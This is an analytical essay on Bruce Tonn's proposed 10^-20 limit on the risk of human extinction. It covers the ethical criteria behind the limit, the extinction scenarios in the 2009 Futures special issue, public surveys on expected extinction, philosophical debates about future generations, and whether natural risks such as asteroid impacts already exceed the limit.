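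Partial progress complicates the calculation further. Knutzen thinks it matters that humanity completes its long-term endeavours "or that further progress be made in this direction". If progress counts, extinction 900 years into a 1,000-year project is less of a loss than extinction now, and the acceptable risk should rise as the project progresses.

### Keeping options open

The Maintaining Options Criterion is the duty to leave future generations free to choose their own paths. Extinction violates it completely because nobody would be left to choose.

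Maintaining options is also the hardest of Tonn's duties to turn into a probability of extinction, because options can disappear while people survive. A limit on extinction risk covers only the most extreme loss of options. A generation might also use up a resource, destroy a habitat or make an irreversible political decision. Tonn and Tonn list a sustainable society and "the essential nature of what it means to be human" as separate obligations, though losing either would surely close off options too.

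One possible illustration treats extinction risk as a budget that generations share. Suppose that people a million years from now are entitled to near certainty of inheriting a world with choices, and that this means all earlier generations together may impose at most a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At 25 years each, there are 40,000 generations, so an equal share is 2.5 × 10^-11 per generation, or 10^-12 a year. The same calculation gives the annual figure for a million-year task with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. This limit is a hundred million times higher than 10^-20.

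Equal shares require a fixed number of generations, because with no end date each share shrinks to zero. Instead, each generation could use half of the remaining budget. The present generation could then take a risk of one in two million, its children one in four million, and so on for ever without exceeding the total. By the 42nd generation, a little over 1,000 years from now, the share would be below 10^-20 a year. This method can therefore produce Tonn's figure, but only as a limit on people in the distant future. They would have far less freedom to take risks than their ancestors had, which is odd for a principle about keeping options open.

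These illustrations weaken one possible argument for the limit, that three separate duties corroborate it by all leading to 10^-20 or less. With fairly ordinary inputs, the duties give anything from 10^-5 to 10^-20, and they converge only if someone chooses the inputs to make them do so. If the estimates share an assumption, such as a very long future or a very large number of people, their agreement may come from that assumption and not from the duties.

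However, Tonn's conclusion does not require the estimates to agree. If people have all three obligations, they must obey the strictest limit. Someone who accepts only one of the criteria still faces a limit at or below 10^-20, provided that Tonn derived it correctly.

### Per year, per decision or in total?

The abstract does not specify what period 10^-20 covers, or whether it applies to one hazard or to all of them together, so the figure can be read in very different ways. Reading it as an annual extinction probability is convenient because it allows comparison with Kent's limit and the Stern Review's assumption.

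If 10^-20 is the limit for a 25-year generation, the annual limit is 4 × 10^-22. If it is the total for the 1,000-year planning horizon in *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, the annual limit is 10^-23. If it is the total for the billion years that Kent thought the Earth had left, the annual limit is 10^-29. If it applies to each decision separately, the annual risk depends on how many dangerous decisions people make. A thousand a year, each at the limit, would add up to 10^-17.

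Tonn's later work is weak evidence that he meant a yearly rate in 2009. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) describes patterns of extinction risk over 1,000 years, which makes most sense if the risk can rise and fall during that time.

The published estimates of extinction risk are all far above the limit on any of these readings, so the difference matters little for them, but it could matter for a single experiment. On one set of assumptions, the physicists at Brookhaven had put the risk from their collider below about 10^-21 over its ten-year life. A risk of 10^-21 would be a hundredth of what an annual limit of 10^-20 allows over those ten years, and a tenth of what the same limit allows if it applies to each decision. But if 10^-20 were the total for all hazards over 1,000 years, the collider alone could use up a tenth of it in a decade.

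### Extending the limits to other species

In *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, published in the *Journal of Cosmology* in 2009, Tonn extended the framework to other species. In 2002 he had wanted to prevent a die-off of species partly because it would kill humans. The 2009 paper applies separate ethical standards to the loss of species.

Tonn found those standards "quite stringent" and argued that the world is nowhere near meeting them, except those for human extinction and the extinction of all life on Earth, which it meets "by chance, not by design". Tonn added that researchers still had much work to do on the "technology" for estimating the probability of massive losses of life and species over 1,000 years.

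It is plausible that the extinction of all life is extremely unlikely. Microbes live deep in rock and under the sea floor, and most of the disasters that threaten people would barely affect them. As long as all humans live on Earth, the risk of human extinction must be at least as high, since anything that killed all life would kill them too. It is probably much higher, because a virus could kill every human and leave most other species unharmed.

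The verdict on species is also hard to reconcile with Tonn's 2002 assumption that a catastrophic die-off of species would inevitably make humans extinct. Under that assumption, such a die-off cannot be more likely than human extinction, so a world with an annual human extinction risk below 10^-20 would also have a die-off risk below 10^-20. It could fail the standard for species only if that standard were even stricter than the one for humans, or if it also covered losses too small to endanger people. The second explanation seems more likely, since species are already disappearing without causing human extinction. If neither is true, Tonn must have given up the 2002 assumption.

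### "By chance, not by design"

The claim about human extinction is the most surprising in the paper, because published estimates of the risk are far above any very strict standard. Tonn may have meant only that no government had set out to meet a standard, which is clearly true. But "by chance" also implies that the world meets the standard, which needs evidence.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. That risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. If the annual risk had been one in 14,000 throughout, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would have been about 10%.

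This method hardly helps to distinguish between very small risks. If the annual risk had been one in ten million, humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving to the present. If it had been 10^-20, which is ten trillion times smaller, survival would have been all but certain. The one-in-87,000 bound is about a million billion times Tonn's limit. The genus *Homo* has a longer track record, which gives a tighter bound, but a bound close to 10^-20 would require a record far longer than the age of the universe.

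The record also mostly covers natural hazards. It includes only about 80 years with nuclear weapons and even fewer with modern biotechnology. A limit based on 200,000 years of earthquakes, eruptions and asteroid impacts provides almost no information about dangers that people have recently created, which account for most of the worry about extinction.

Even if the published estimates are probably wrong, it doesn't follow that the world meets a limit of 10^-20. Someone who gives the Stern Review's figure a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, and is certain that otherwise there is no risk, would still estimate the risk for the coming year at 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9, which is a hundred billion times too high. To believe that the world meets the limit, they would have to give the Stern figure a chance of no more than one in 10^17. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence, especially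 if the methods for estimating the risk do not yet exist.

The abstract of the *Journal of Cosmology* paper gives no figure, so Tonn might have had a looser standard in mind there. If the annual limit were one in a million, for example, the claim could be true of natural hazards, but it would still contradict most published estimates of the total risk. A more charitable reading is that Tonn was comparing failures people can see, such as deaths from pollution and the loss of species, with one they can't, since nothing obvious shows that humans are about to go extinct. But the standard concerns what might happen, not what has happened so far.

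Five years later, Tonn had moved away from the reassuring view. He and Stiefel wrote that "many agree that the risk of human extinction is high and intolerable", and asked what societies should do if an estimate exceeds the acceptable threshold.

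## What did the 2009 special issue of Futures say about human extinction?

In December 2009, *Futures* published a special issue on human extinction (volume 41, issue 10), edited by Bruce Tonn and the risk researcher Donald MacGregor. Tonn's paper on acceptable risk had appeared separately in September, in issue 7. The contributors to the special issue mostly wrote about how extinction could happen. None of their abstracts proposes a limit on the risk, whether 10^-20 or a looser one.

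Tonn and MacGregor's (2009) three-page introduction, *Are we doomed?*, presented the articles as broadly agreeing that it would be difficult to kill every last human, but that an unlikely combination of nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions might do it. No article's abstract mentions AI, though participants in the Oxford survey had ranked it joint first among the causes of extinction a year earlier. That omission may partly explain why AI researchers later took little notice of the issue.

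*Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth*, by the futurist Joseph Coates (2009), covers the widest range of dangers. Coates complained of hype about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about the collapse of society, while hardly anyone considered when a catastrophe from space might come or how to prepare for it. He proposed a scale of devastation based on the number of deaths, a timeline from now to the end of the Earth, and a set of questions for policymakers. Kent derived his limits from the same two quantities, deaths and time, but a scale of deaths only ranks disasters. To turn it into a limit, someone would have to decide how often each level of devastation is tolerable, as HSE did for accidents that kill 50 people.

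### How to write an extinction scenario

In futures studies, a scenario is a written story about how the future might unfold. The writer usually picks a time span and a few driving forces, then works out how one event could lead to the next. In an extinction scenario the ending is already known, so the writer has to find a believable route to it. Lopes and colleagues (2009), in *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, gave such stories a framework, apparently the first of its kind. Their reason was that people who explore what could destroy them may learn "how to change before catastrophe strikes".

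Novelists wrote about human extinction long before futures researchers did. Tonn and Tonn (2009), in *A literary human extinction scenario*, summarised Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, an 1826 novel about the destruction of the human race, and compared it with modern futures studies.

The editors contributed a scenario of their own. Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A singular chain of events*, built theirs from three blocks:

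1. Several events kill a large part of the population within a few years.
2. Civilisation and its technology regress, and the population shrinks further.
3. Global environmental changes follow, and the remaining humans are not prepared to handle them.

The last human being dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000.

The first block alone is not enough to cause extinction. If a disaster killed 99.9% of the eight billion people alive today, eight million would be left, roughly as many as lived on Earth before farming. The second block matters because it takes away what the survivors would need in the third. An industrial society might survive a drastic change in the climate with shelters, stored food and machines, but a few scattered bands without them might not. People might be able to break this chain, for example by storing seeds and technical knowledge where survivors of the first block could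 find them.

Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, likewise thought that humans are much harder to exterminate than people usually imagine, and that almost no single event could do it, "except a sudden burst of the planet". Goux-Baudiment therefore wrote a chain of events lasting 150 years, in which climate change and other current trends reinforce one another while people respond with apathy, inefficiency and political calculation. The story could use only what was known in 2009, at least in theory, and could include no radical break with the present. These limits make the story more believable but steer it away from dangers that would come from a technological breakthrough.

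### What can a scenario show about probability?

Goux-Baudiment called the result "a very possible" future and left readers to judge whether it was about to happen. A scenario can show that a route to extinction is coherent, which is useful if someone has assumed there isn't one, but it cannot show how likely that route is. More scenarios would not be stronger evidence of danger, because the contributors set out to write stories that end in extinction.

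To get a probability, someone would have to estimate each step given the steps before it and multiply:

P(extinction by this route) = P(block 1) × P(block 2, given 1) × P(block 3, given 1 and 2)

If each block of *A singular chain of events* has a one-in-ten chance, the whole route has a one-in-1,000 chance over roughly 1,000 years, or an average of about one in a million a year. There is no particular reason to believe these inputs. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so estimates of its probability are deeply uncertain.

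Still, a limit as strict as Tonn's changes how a scenario can be used. If 10^-20 is an annual limit, it allows a total risk of 10^-17 over 1,000 years. If the three blocks were equally likely, each could have at most a one in 460,000 chance. If the first block has even a 1% chance, which does not seem excessive in a world with thousands of nuclear weapons, the other two together must have a chance below one in a million billion. Anyone who thinks the world meets the limit, as Tonn apparently did that same year, ought to be able to say which step in Tonn's scenario is so close to impossible.

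A single scenario can only give a minimum for the total risk, because extinction could happen in other ways. But readers are also likely to overestimate the probability of the scenario they are reading, because each added detail often makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

*The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) presents the scenario with the earliest deadline, running from 2010 to around 2080. Global warming brings famine, flooding and wars over resources. Terrorists and a new world order play a part in the release of a series of lethal engineered organisms. Finally, an object hits the Earth, causing earthquakes, tsunamis and an ice age. The wars and the terrorism might well follow from the warming, but the impact is unrelated to either. Asteroids a kilometre across strike about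 once every half a million years, so the chance of one arriving in a given 70-year period is about one in 7,000. The probability of the whole scenario is therefore roughly 7,000 times lower than the probability of the rest of it.

Carpenter and Bishop based the scenario partly on history. In *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events* (2009), they examined the causes of prehistoric extinctions, past catastrophes and recent losses of species, looking for the kinds of interaction that human extinction would require. The fossil record is reasonable evidence that several stresses at once can do more damage than one, but it is much weaker evidence about engineered organisms, or about a species that can foresee a disaster and store food.

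### Warming, war and falling fertility

The other contributors chose different causes and very different dates.

| Scenario | Main causes | When humanity ends |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Bishop | Warming, engineered organisms, an impact | About 2080 |
| Morgan | Nuclear war or runaway warming | Possibly within 100 years |
| Goux-Baudiment | Climate change and other current trends | After 150 years |
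| Jones | Runaway warming | After about 500 years |
| Tonn and MacGregor | Sudden population loss, regression, environmental change | By 3000 |
| Bainbridge | Too few births | After about 1,000 years |

In most of these stories, people would see civilisation failing long before the end. But Jones (2009) argued in *Gaia bites back* that human and planetary feedback loops could push the Earth into a new, stable climate, below the boiling point of water but too hot for people, and that human development could go on flourishing until the "bitter end". If Jones is right, a society's prosperity is not evidence that it is safe, and it may get little warning.

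In *World on fire*, Morgan (2009) covered global warming and nuclear war, which he called two "fires" that industrial civilisation had lit. His nuclear scenarios come from the writer Carol Moore, who sorted the ways a war might start into accident, aggression, pre-emption and retaliation. Morgan considered an accident the most likely. He cited Alan Phillips's list of 20 mishaps that might have set off a nuclear war. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of getting through all 20 without a war was 82%, about the same as surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of getting through seven was less than even.

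This is the closest any of the scenarios is known to come to a calculation of risk, and the arithmetic is right. But the 1% and the 10% are only suppositions, and the result is the chance of a war, not of extinction. To get from war to extinction, Morgan relied on Moore's assumption that any nuclear exchange would escalate until the combatants had used most of the world's 20,000 weapons, and a long nuclear winter would follow. Even then, he allowed that a few mutated survivors might live on, but he thought that with civilisation gone, it would hardly matter whether humans were technically extinct. It matters a great deal for a limit like Tonn's, because a disaster with survivors does not count towards it.

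On warming, Morgan relied heavily on the scientist James Lovelock, who had predicted in 2006 that billions would die by the end of the century and that a few breeding pairs would survive in the Arctic. Lovelock admitted in 2012 that he had been alarmist. Morgan's criticism of official climate reports has held up better. Morgan argued that they described a fairly smooth rise in temperature and gave too little weight to abrupt changes. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases methane and carbon dioxide, which cause more warming and more thawing.

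Morgan's moral argument was also the closest to Tonn's. He described extinction as a "second death", in which unborn generations are lost along with the living, and wrote of the right of the unborn to exist. He drew practical conclusions from this, above all that countries should enforce the United Nations ban on wars of aggression, but he did not give a figure for the acceptable risk of extinction.

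In *Demographic collapse*, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2009) argued that humans could die out in 1,000 years without any violence, simply by having too few children. Fertility in every European Union country was already too low to sustain the population, and a global culture could spread the same habits everywhere. The United States was an exception at the time, which Bainbridge attributed largely to births among immigrants and unmarried women. American fertility has since fallen to about 1.6 children per woman, well below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

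The date holds up if one accepts the premise. If a population of eight billion had 30-year generations and a fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman everywhere, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and some 100,000 people would remain after 1,000 years. At a rate of 1.2, about 60 would remain. The premise is weaker, because fertility would have to stay low in every community for more than 30 generations. A group of one million people that maintained a rate of 2.5, and whose children stayed in it, would number more than 300 million after the same period.

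Geruso and Spears (2023) make a more modest version of the argument, which does not require the population to fall to zero. Demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetime of children born today, and the decline could be fast. Geruso and Spears worry that a small population could succumb to a threat that a larger one would survive. Low fertility would then be something like an early step in the kind of chain of events that Tonn and MacGregor described.

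Bainbridge found both the moderate and the radical remedies for low fertility unsatisfactory, and suggested that humans might survive only by evolving into "something that is no longer human". It is debatable whether that would be survival, so an acceptable risk of human extinction means little unless the definition of extinction specifies whether it includes replacement by humanity's own descendants.

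### Do people expect humanity to die out?

The issue also included *Beliefs about human extinction*, in which Tonn (2009) surveyed almost 600 people on the web about the future. Forty-five per cent said they believed humans would become extinct.

The 45% figure has no time limit. Many of those who expected extinction thought it could come within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away. The share who expected it within 1,000 years must therefore be lower than 45%, and would be about 22% if half of those who expected extinction chose the earlier dates. Randle and Eckersley (2015) correctly noted in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* that the timeframe was long. Without a time limit, 45% is arguably low, since any constant risk eventually adds up to near certainty. Some of the respondents who did not expect extinction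 may have been thinking of a nearer future.

Tonn then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of a "yes" when the others stay the same. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. The odds were also higher for older people, people who thought humans have little control over their future, and people who thought about the future more and could imagine it better.

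The last result seems at odds with *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006), which appears to report the same survey, with 572 respondents from 24 countries, about 45% of whom expected extinction. That paper found that people who thought about the future a lot and imagined it clearly tended to be optimistic about it. Both findings can be true if these people were optimistic about the coming decades and expected extinction much later. Most respondents took the word "future" to mean something fairly close. The median answer was ten years ahead, and their ability to imagine the future went "dark" after 15 to 20 years.

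The 45% figure may well be too high for the general public, though nobody can tell by how much. A web survey about the future probably attracts people who already think about the future, and Tonn's regression found that such people are more likely to expect extinction. A random sample of 572 people would give a margin of error of about four percentage points, but a survey of this kind is unlikely to reach a random sample. If the two papers reporting 45% used the same answers, their agreement does not make the figure more reliable.

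Randle and Eckersley had a better sample. In early 2013 they surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia through an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and region. Twenty-four per cent put the chance that humans would be wiped out within 100 years at 50% or more, ranging from 19% in Britain to 30% in the United States. The average estimate was about 25%. The youngest group was twice as likely as the oldest to give a chance of 50% or more. Tonn had found the opposite pattern for age, although the questions were different.

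The average of 25% per century is close to the 19% given by the experts in Oxford, but the question's wording probably inflated it. Respondents chose a whole number from 0, for no chance or almost none, to 10, for practical certainty. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million could only answer 0, as could someone who thought it was one in 10^20. Neither survey asked what risk people would accept.

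Randle and Eckersley's results also cast doubt on the hope that imagining a catastrophe will move people to prevent it. Among respondents who thought extinction at least as likely as not, 60% agreed that the future looks so grim that people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love, compared with 44% of the rest. About the same share of each group (77% and 78%) agreed that humanity needs to transform its way of life.

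## Can the three obligations be defended?

Tonn's limits matter only if people alive now have the three obligations. An obvious reason to doubt this is that people normally owe a duty to someone, and if humanity dies out, most of the people they would owe these duties to will never exist.

### Fairness to people who may never exist

Suppose that people today do something that might kill everyone alive in 2300. The disaster would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived after them. The Fairness Criterion might forbid the gamble for the sake of either group, but the arguments for the two groups are very different.

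Even the victims in 2300 raise what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A person's identity depends on a particular egg and sperm, so conception a moment earlier or later would probably have produced somebody else. Any large policy affects when people meet and have children and, within a few generations, who exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would have been born if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

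The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of Parfit's examples. A community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the people in the depleted world would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources, and their lives are still worth living, so the choice does not make them worse off. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community did nothing wrong.

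Few philosophers accept that conclusion. Many avoid it by judging outcomes by the total wellbeing of whoever exists. But this leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with very good lives. It also gives up on fairness, since a duty to increase total wellbeing does not require treating anybody fairly.

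Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, tries to show that the victims themselves have a complaint. In another of Parfit's cases, a community buries nuclear waste to gain a slightly higher standard of living, and centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about 40. Those people would not have existed under a safer policy. Kumar draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People choosing a principle cannot know exactly whom it will affect, so Kumar considers "standpoints", the interests that anyone in a given situation would typically have. Anyone living near the waste will have an interest in not dying at 40.

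Risk is general in the same way. A man works out his chance of going bald by 50 by looking at how many men like him go bald by then. Likewise, the community can put the people of the distant future at risk even though its choice determines who they are.

One might object that the victims wouldn't mind. Parfit imagined someone with a short but worthwhile life who learns that his mother violated one of his rights by conceiving him, and says he would waive that right. Kumar replies that people can be glad to exist and still blame those who gambled with the lives of whoever came later. A speeding driver who narrowly misses a child has wronged the child, even though the child is unharmed.

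I find no comparable reply for the people who would have lived in 2400.

Kumar's standpoints do not include an interest in existing, and existence is the only thing the gamble threatens to take from the people who would fit them. In a footnote, Kumar says that if nobody who fits a standpoint ever exists, the choice was still wrong but wrongs no one.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result about extinction itself in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argued that, for a contractualist, extinction is wrong because of the pain, early death and psychological harm it causes people who exist. On this view, the end of civilisation does not make it wrong, and neither do the millions of births it prevents, since someone who is never conceived has no standpoint from which to reject anything.

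In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge this argument's assumptions about merely possible people. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard give two reasons to think that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. First, most people think that creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it, so it would be odd to deny that a good life can be a benefit. Second, people born since the Cold War are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, although many of these people would never have been born if the war had happened.

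Even if existence is a benefit, it does not follow that anyone has a claim to it. Kaczmarek and Beard themselves call the step from benefit to claim "far more controversial". If possible people had such a claim, a couple who chose not to have children would be treating someone unfairly, which hardly anyone believes. A defender could reply that the claim is weak and the couple's own wishes easily outweigh it, but then only an enormous number of such claims, added together, could support a limit like 10^-20.

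Contractualists compare objections one person at a time rather than adding them together, and Kumar discounts each objection by the likelihood of the harm. Someone in 2300 who faces a one-in-a-million annual risk of death has the same complaint whether the disaster would kill one person or everybody. This supports the loosest version of fairness in the earlier illustrations, with a limit of about 10^-6 a year. The version that reached 10^-20 added up losses across everyone who might ever live, and on a contractualist view most of those people have no complaint.

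Deferring to the caution of the people at risk might lead to a stricter limit. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a hiker who is leading a roped group in bad weather and cannot consult the others, but knows that a few of them would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that decision-makers should give extra weight to the most risk-averse people they affect.

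Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that a choice can determine how future people feel about risk. In their example, a parent can have a child now, who has an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or the parent can wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the standards of the child it produces, because the cautious child's standards favor waiting and the risk-loving child's favor the gamble.

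Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty to avoid "significant risks of unconsented harm" explains the hiking case more naturally. That duty would protect the people of 2300, but a risk of 10^-19 hardly seems significant.

Extreme caution does not clearly favour survival. Pettigrew argues that a sufficiently risk-averse utilitarian should want to make extinction more likely, because survival could lead to a long and miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that reducing the risk of a miserable future directly would be better, and that trying to hasten extinction might well increase that risk.

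### Is it bad to stop halfway?

The Unfinished Business Criterion avoids the problem of the missing victims, because stopping a worthwhile project halfway can be bad even if nobody is left to regret it. Knutzen develops this idea by distinguishing the value of continuing something from the value of making progress towards a goal. It may be good for people to go on making art, but they would never be finished. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it.

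Humanity has a reason to finish a project it has started only if the goal is worth reaching. If it is, people can share in an achievement they will not live to see, like the early runners in a relay race that lasts several lifetimes.

Knutzen considers the objection that progress is worthless unless it makes somebody's life better. If a chain of people held lights that formed a beautiful pattern from space, but nobody ever saw it, the exercise would be pointless. Scientific progress that benefits no one might seem equally pointless. Knutzen replies that understanding nature is a real good, which the people pursuing it can recognise and which can give their lives meaning. Finding out how common intelligent life is would seem meaningful even if it left everyone exactly as well off as before. The reply is reasonable, but it will not persuade someone already convinced that only wellbeing matters.

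A harder problem is that unfinished business would give no reason to prevent extinction if humanity had completed all its worthwhile projects or had never begun any. Knutzen accepts this and offers unfinished business as one reason among several.

Knutzen does not say how much weight that reason has, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it. Kumar's work suggests this might be because people usually give duties they owe to one another priority over impersonal ones. Without knowing how strong the reason is, we cannot use it to judge whether a risk of 10^-6 or 10^-20 is too high.

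It also fits badly with a threshold rule, which could forbid choosing a shorter future in which humanity reaches its full potential over a long one with little cultural achievement. Knutzen suggests that the shorter future could be more meaningful and therefore worth choosing.

### What the living owe the dead

*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), by Kaczmarek and Beard, argues that extinction would wrong past generations. Earlier generations gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile, even if everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out and no future people existed to object.

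Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. They think Jeff has wronged Michael. Under their Unfinished Business Account, if someone makes a great sacrifice that was not required of them, reasonably expecting it to let another person achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good. Knutzen's view does not depend on this account, and Knutzen is sceptical of reasons based on the past.

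Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). In one of her examples, someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will spend it on their children's education. If the neighbours renovate their kitchen instead, she sees no betrayal of trust, because they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust but may have a good enough excuse, since spending the money on education would require a sacrifice from them.

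Finneron-Burns also argued that it is unclear what it means to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice. If soldiers died in the 1940s so that later generations could live in peace, it is hard to say how many generations would be enough. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that it is always better for it to be more so.

That answers the objection but makes it harder to derive a limit, because nothing marks the point at which the living have done enough. Kaczmarek and Beard do limit the duty by the sacrifice it requires. The dead cannot oblige anyone to make a greater sacrifice than they made, and the duty should broadly fit the interests of those who bear it. Jeff may owe it to Michael to stop drinking heavily, but he surely doesn't owe it to him never to cross a road. So the duty weakens as precautions require more sacrifice, whereas a threshold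 rule ignores how much they require.

Many of the dead also made their sacrifices for something other than human survival, such as their country's freedom. Some might have accepted a small risk of extinction to secure it.

### Does someone have to be there to choose?

Extinction may not violate the Maintaining Options Criterion, even though it looks like the most complete violation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power between the living and later generations, which means the living could reduce their successors' options to "an inadequate range". This is a good reason for a duty to protect those options, but if there are no successors, nobody has too few options. Like the duty to end hunger, a duty to leave later people free to choose seems to apply only if there are later people.

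Tonn and Tonn list preventing extinction separately from maintaining options. Listing it separately would be redundant if the duty to maintain options already required preventing extinction, though they may have done so only for emphasis.

One reply is that generations overlap. Any disaster that ended humanity would strike people already alive, many of them young, and would take away every choice they had. Tonn and Tonn advise futurists to talk about children and grandchildren, citing John Rawls's argument that a just society must consider at least the next two generations. This reply doesn't rely on the interests of people who never exist. However, a disaster that killed the same young people but left survivors elsewhere would take just as much from them, so the overlap between generations is no special reason to prevent extinction.

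A better reply is that extinction is irreversible. If humanity survives, a later generation can still decide to stop having children. People disagree about whether a long human future would be good, and their descendants may understand the question better. The living therefore have a reason to leave the decision open, even if they owe nothing to later generations.

This version of the duty is plausible, but it treats the chance to decide later as one benefit to weigh against others. It also counts against some ways of preventing extinction. A government that took total control of its citizens to push the risk of extinction below 10^-20 might leave them with hardly any options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention permanent totalitarianism as one way a long future could be miserable.

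### Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

*How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) describes two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, which leaves a billion survivors in the larger world and causes human extinction in the smaller one.

On an equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, because extinction is bad only if the process of dying out is bad. On a further-loss view, extinction is much worse, because it also prevents everything of value that might have followed. Kellis and Torres count among the sources of the equivalence view both Scanlon's contractualism and Jan Narveson's version of utilitarianism, which favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people".

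Someone who holds an equivalence view has no reason to set a stricter limit for extinction than for a disaster that kills as many people but leaves survivors. That limit could still be very strict. Kent's was 10^-15 before he counted future lives, and counting them lowered it to 10^-22.

| View | What counts against the risk | Illustrative annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence, comparing one person at a time | Each person's own chance of dying | 10^-6 |
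| Equivalence, adding up deaths | The deaths of everyone alive | 10^-15 |
| Further loss, counting every future life | Those deaths and all the lives that would have followed | 10^-22 |

Someone who holds an equivalence view could reach 10^-20 only by adding a strong aversion to large disasters and applying it to the world with a billion survivors too.

The usual objection to equivalence views is that they imply nothing bad would have happened if humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children. Equivalence theorists can reply that it is hard to say whom such an ending would harm, and that they can still condemn any realistic route to extinction because it would involve terrible suffering. Kellis and Torres are not convinced that the absence of humans would itself be bad, although they think a long human future would be good if people's lives were worthwhile.

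They worry mainly about what further-loss views might require of living people. If future lives count for enough, perhaps doctors should leave their patients to work on humanity's long-term survival. Health professionals who hold these views might also try to stop people from getting contraceptives if a population collapse seemed to threaten the species. The best reply is that a further loss can matter without overriding everything else. Toby Ord has proposed spending 1% of the world's income, about $1 trillion in 2023, on existential risk. Kellis and Torres note that the money could come from military spending or travel instead of humanitarian aid. But a fixed limit of 10^-20 would rule out such a compromise, because it would apply whatever the cost.

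A further loss also need not grow with the number of people who might have lived. In a paper summarised by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton notes that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total cannot explain why losing the utopia would be so much worse. The philosopher Johann Frick values humanity for its own sake, but not simply for how long it lasts. He imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives but loses much of what makes it valuable, such as its traditions and sense of history.

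Knutzen's account is also a further-loss view of this limited kind, and it makes unfinished business the most defensible of the three criteria. It explains why extinction would be worse than a disaster with survivors, without relying on a victim who never exists or on the claim that adding happy people makes the world better. Fairness is the better basis for a numerical limit, but that limit covers only people who will be alive when a disaster strikes, and it is close to those regulators already use. Someone who accepts both criteria has a reason to keep the risk of extinction below 10^-6 a year, but neither criterion shows how far below.

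## Could anyone check or apply a limit of one in 10^20?

A government that accepted Tonn's limit would have to find out whether the current risk is within it, judge new projects against it, and decide what to do if the risk is too high. The risk from asteroids alone exceeds the limit.

### Does the limit cover natural risks?

An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, an annual probability of 10^-8. Kent took this estimate from the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison. Such an impact would very likely cause mass extinctions and might well wipe out humans. Kent allowed up to a factor of ten for the chance that some people would survive, which gives a natural extinction risk of between 10^-9 and 10^-8 a year. Even the lower figure is 100 billion times Tonn's limit.

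These figures are long-run averages, and the risk in the near future is probably lower. Baum (2015) notes in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that NASA's survey of near-Earth objects significantly reduced estimates of the risk of a large impact over the next century or so. Even if the survey had cut the risk a millionfold, the remaining 10^-15 a year would still be 100,000 times the limit of 10^-20.

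Humanity's survival record is less useful here because it gives only an upper bound on the natural risk, about one in 87,000 a year, and so cannot show that this risk exceeds the limit. The record may also be misleading because of what Beard and colleagues call an "anthropic shadow". Observers cannot find in their history a disaster that would have prevented them from existing, however likely it was. Counting the asteroids now in orbit largely avoids this problem.

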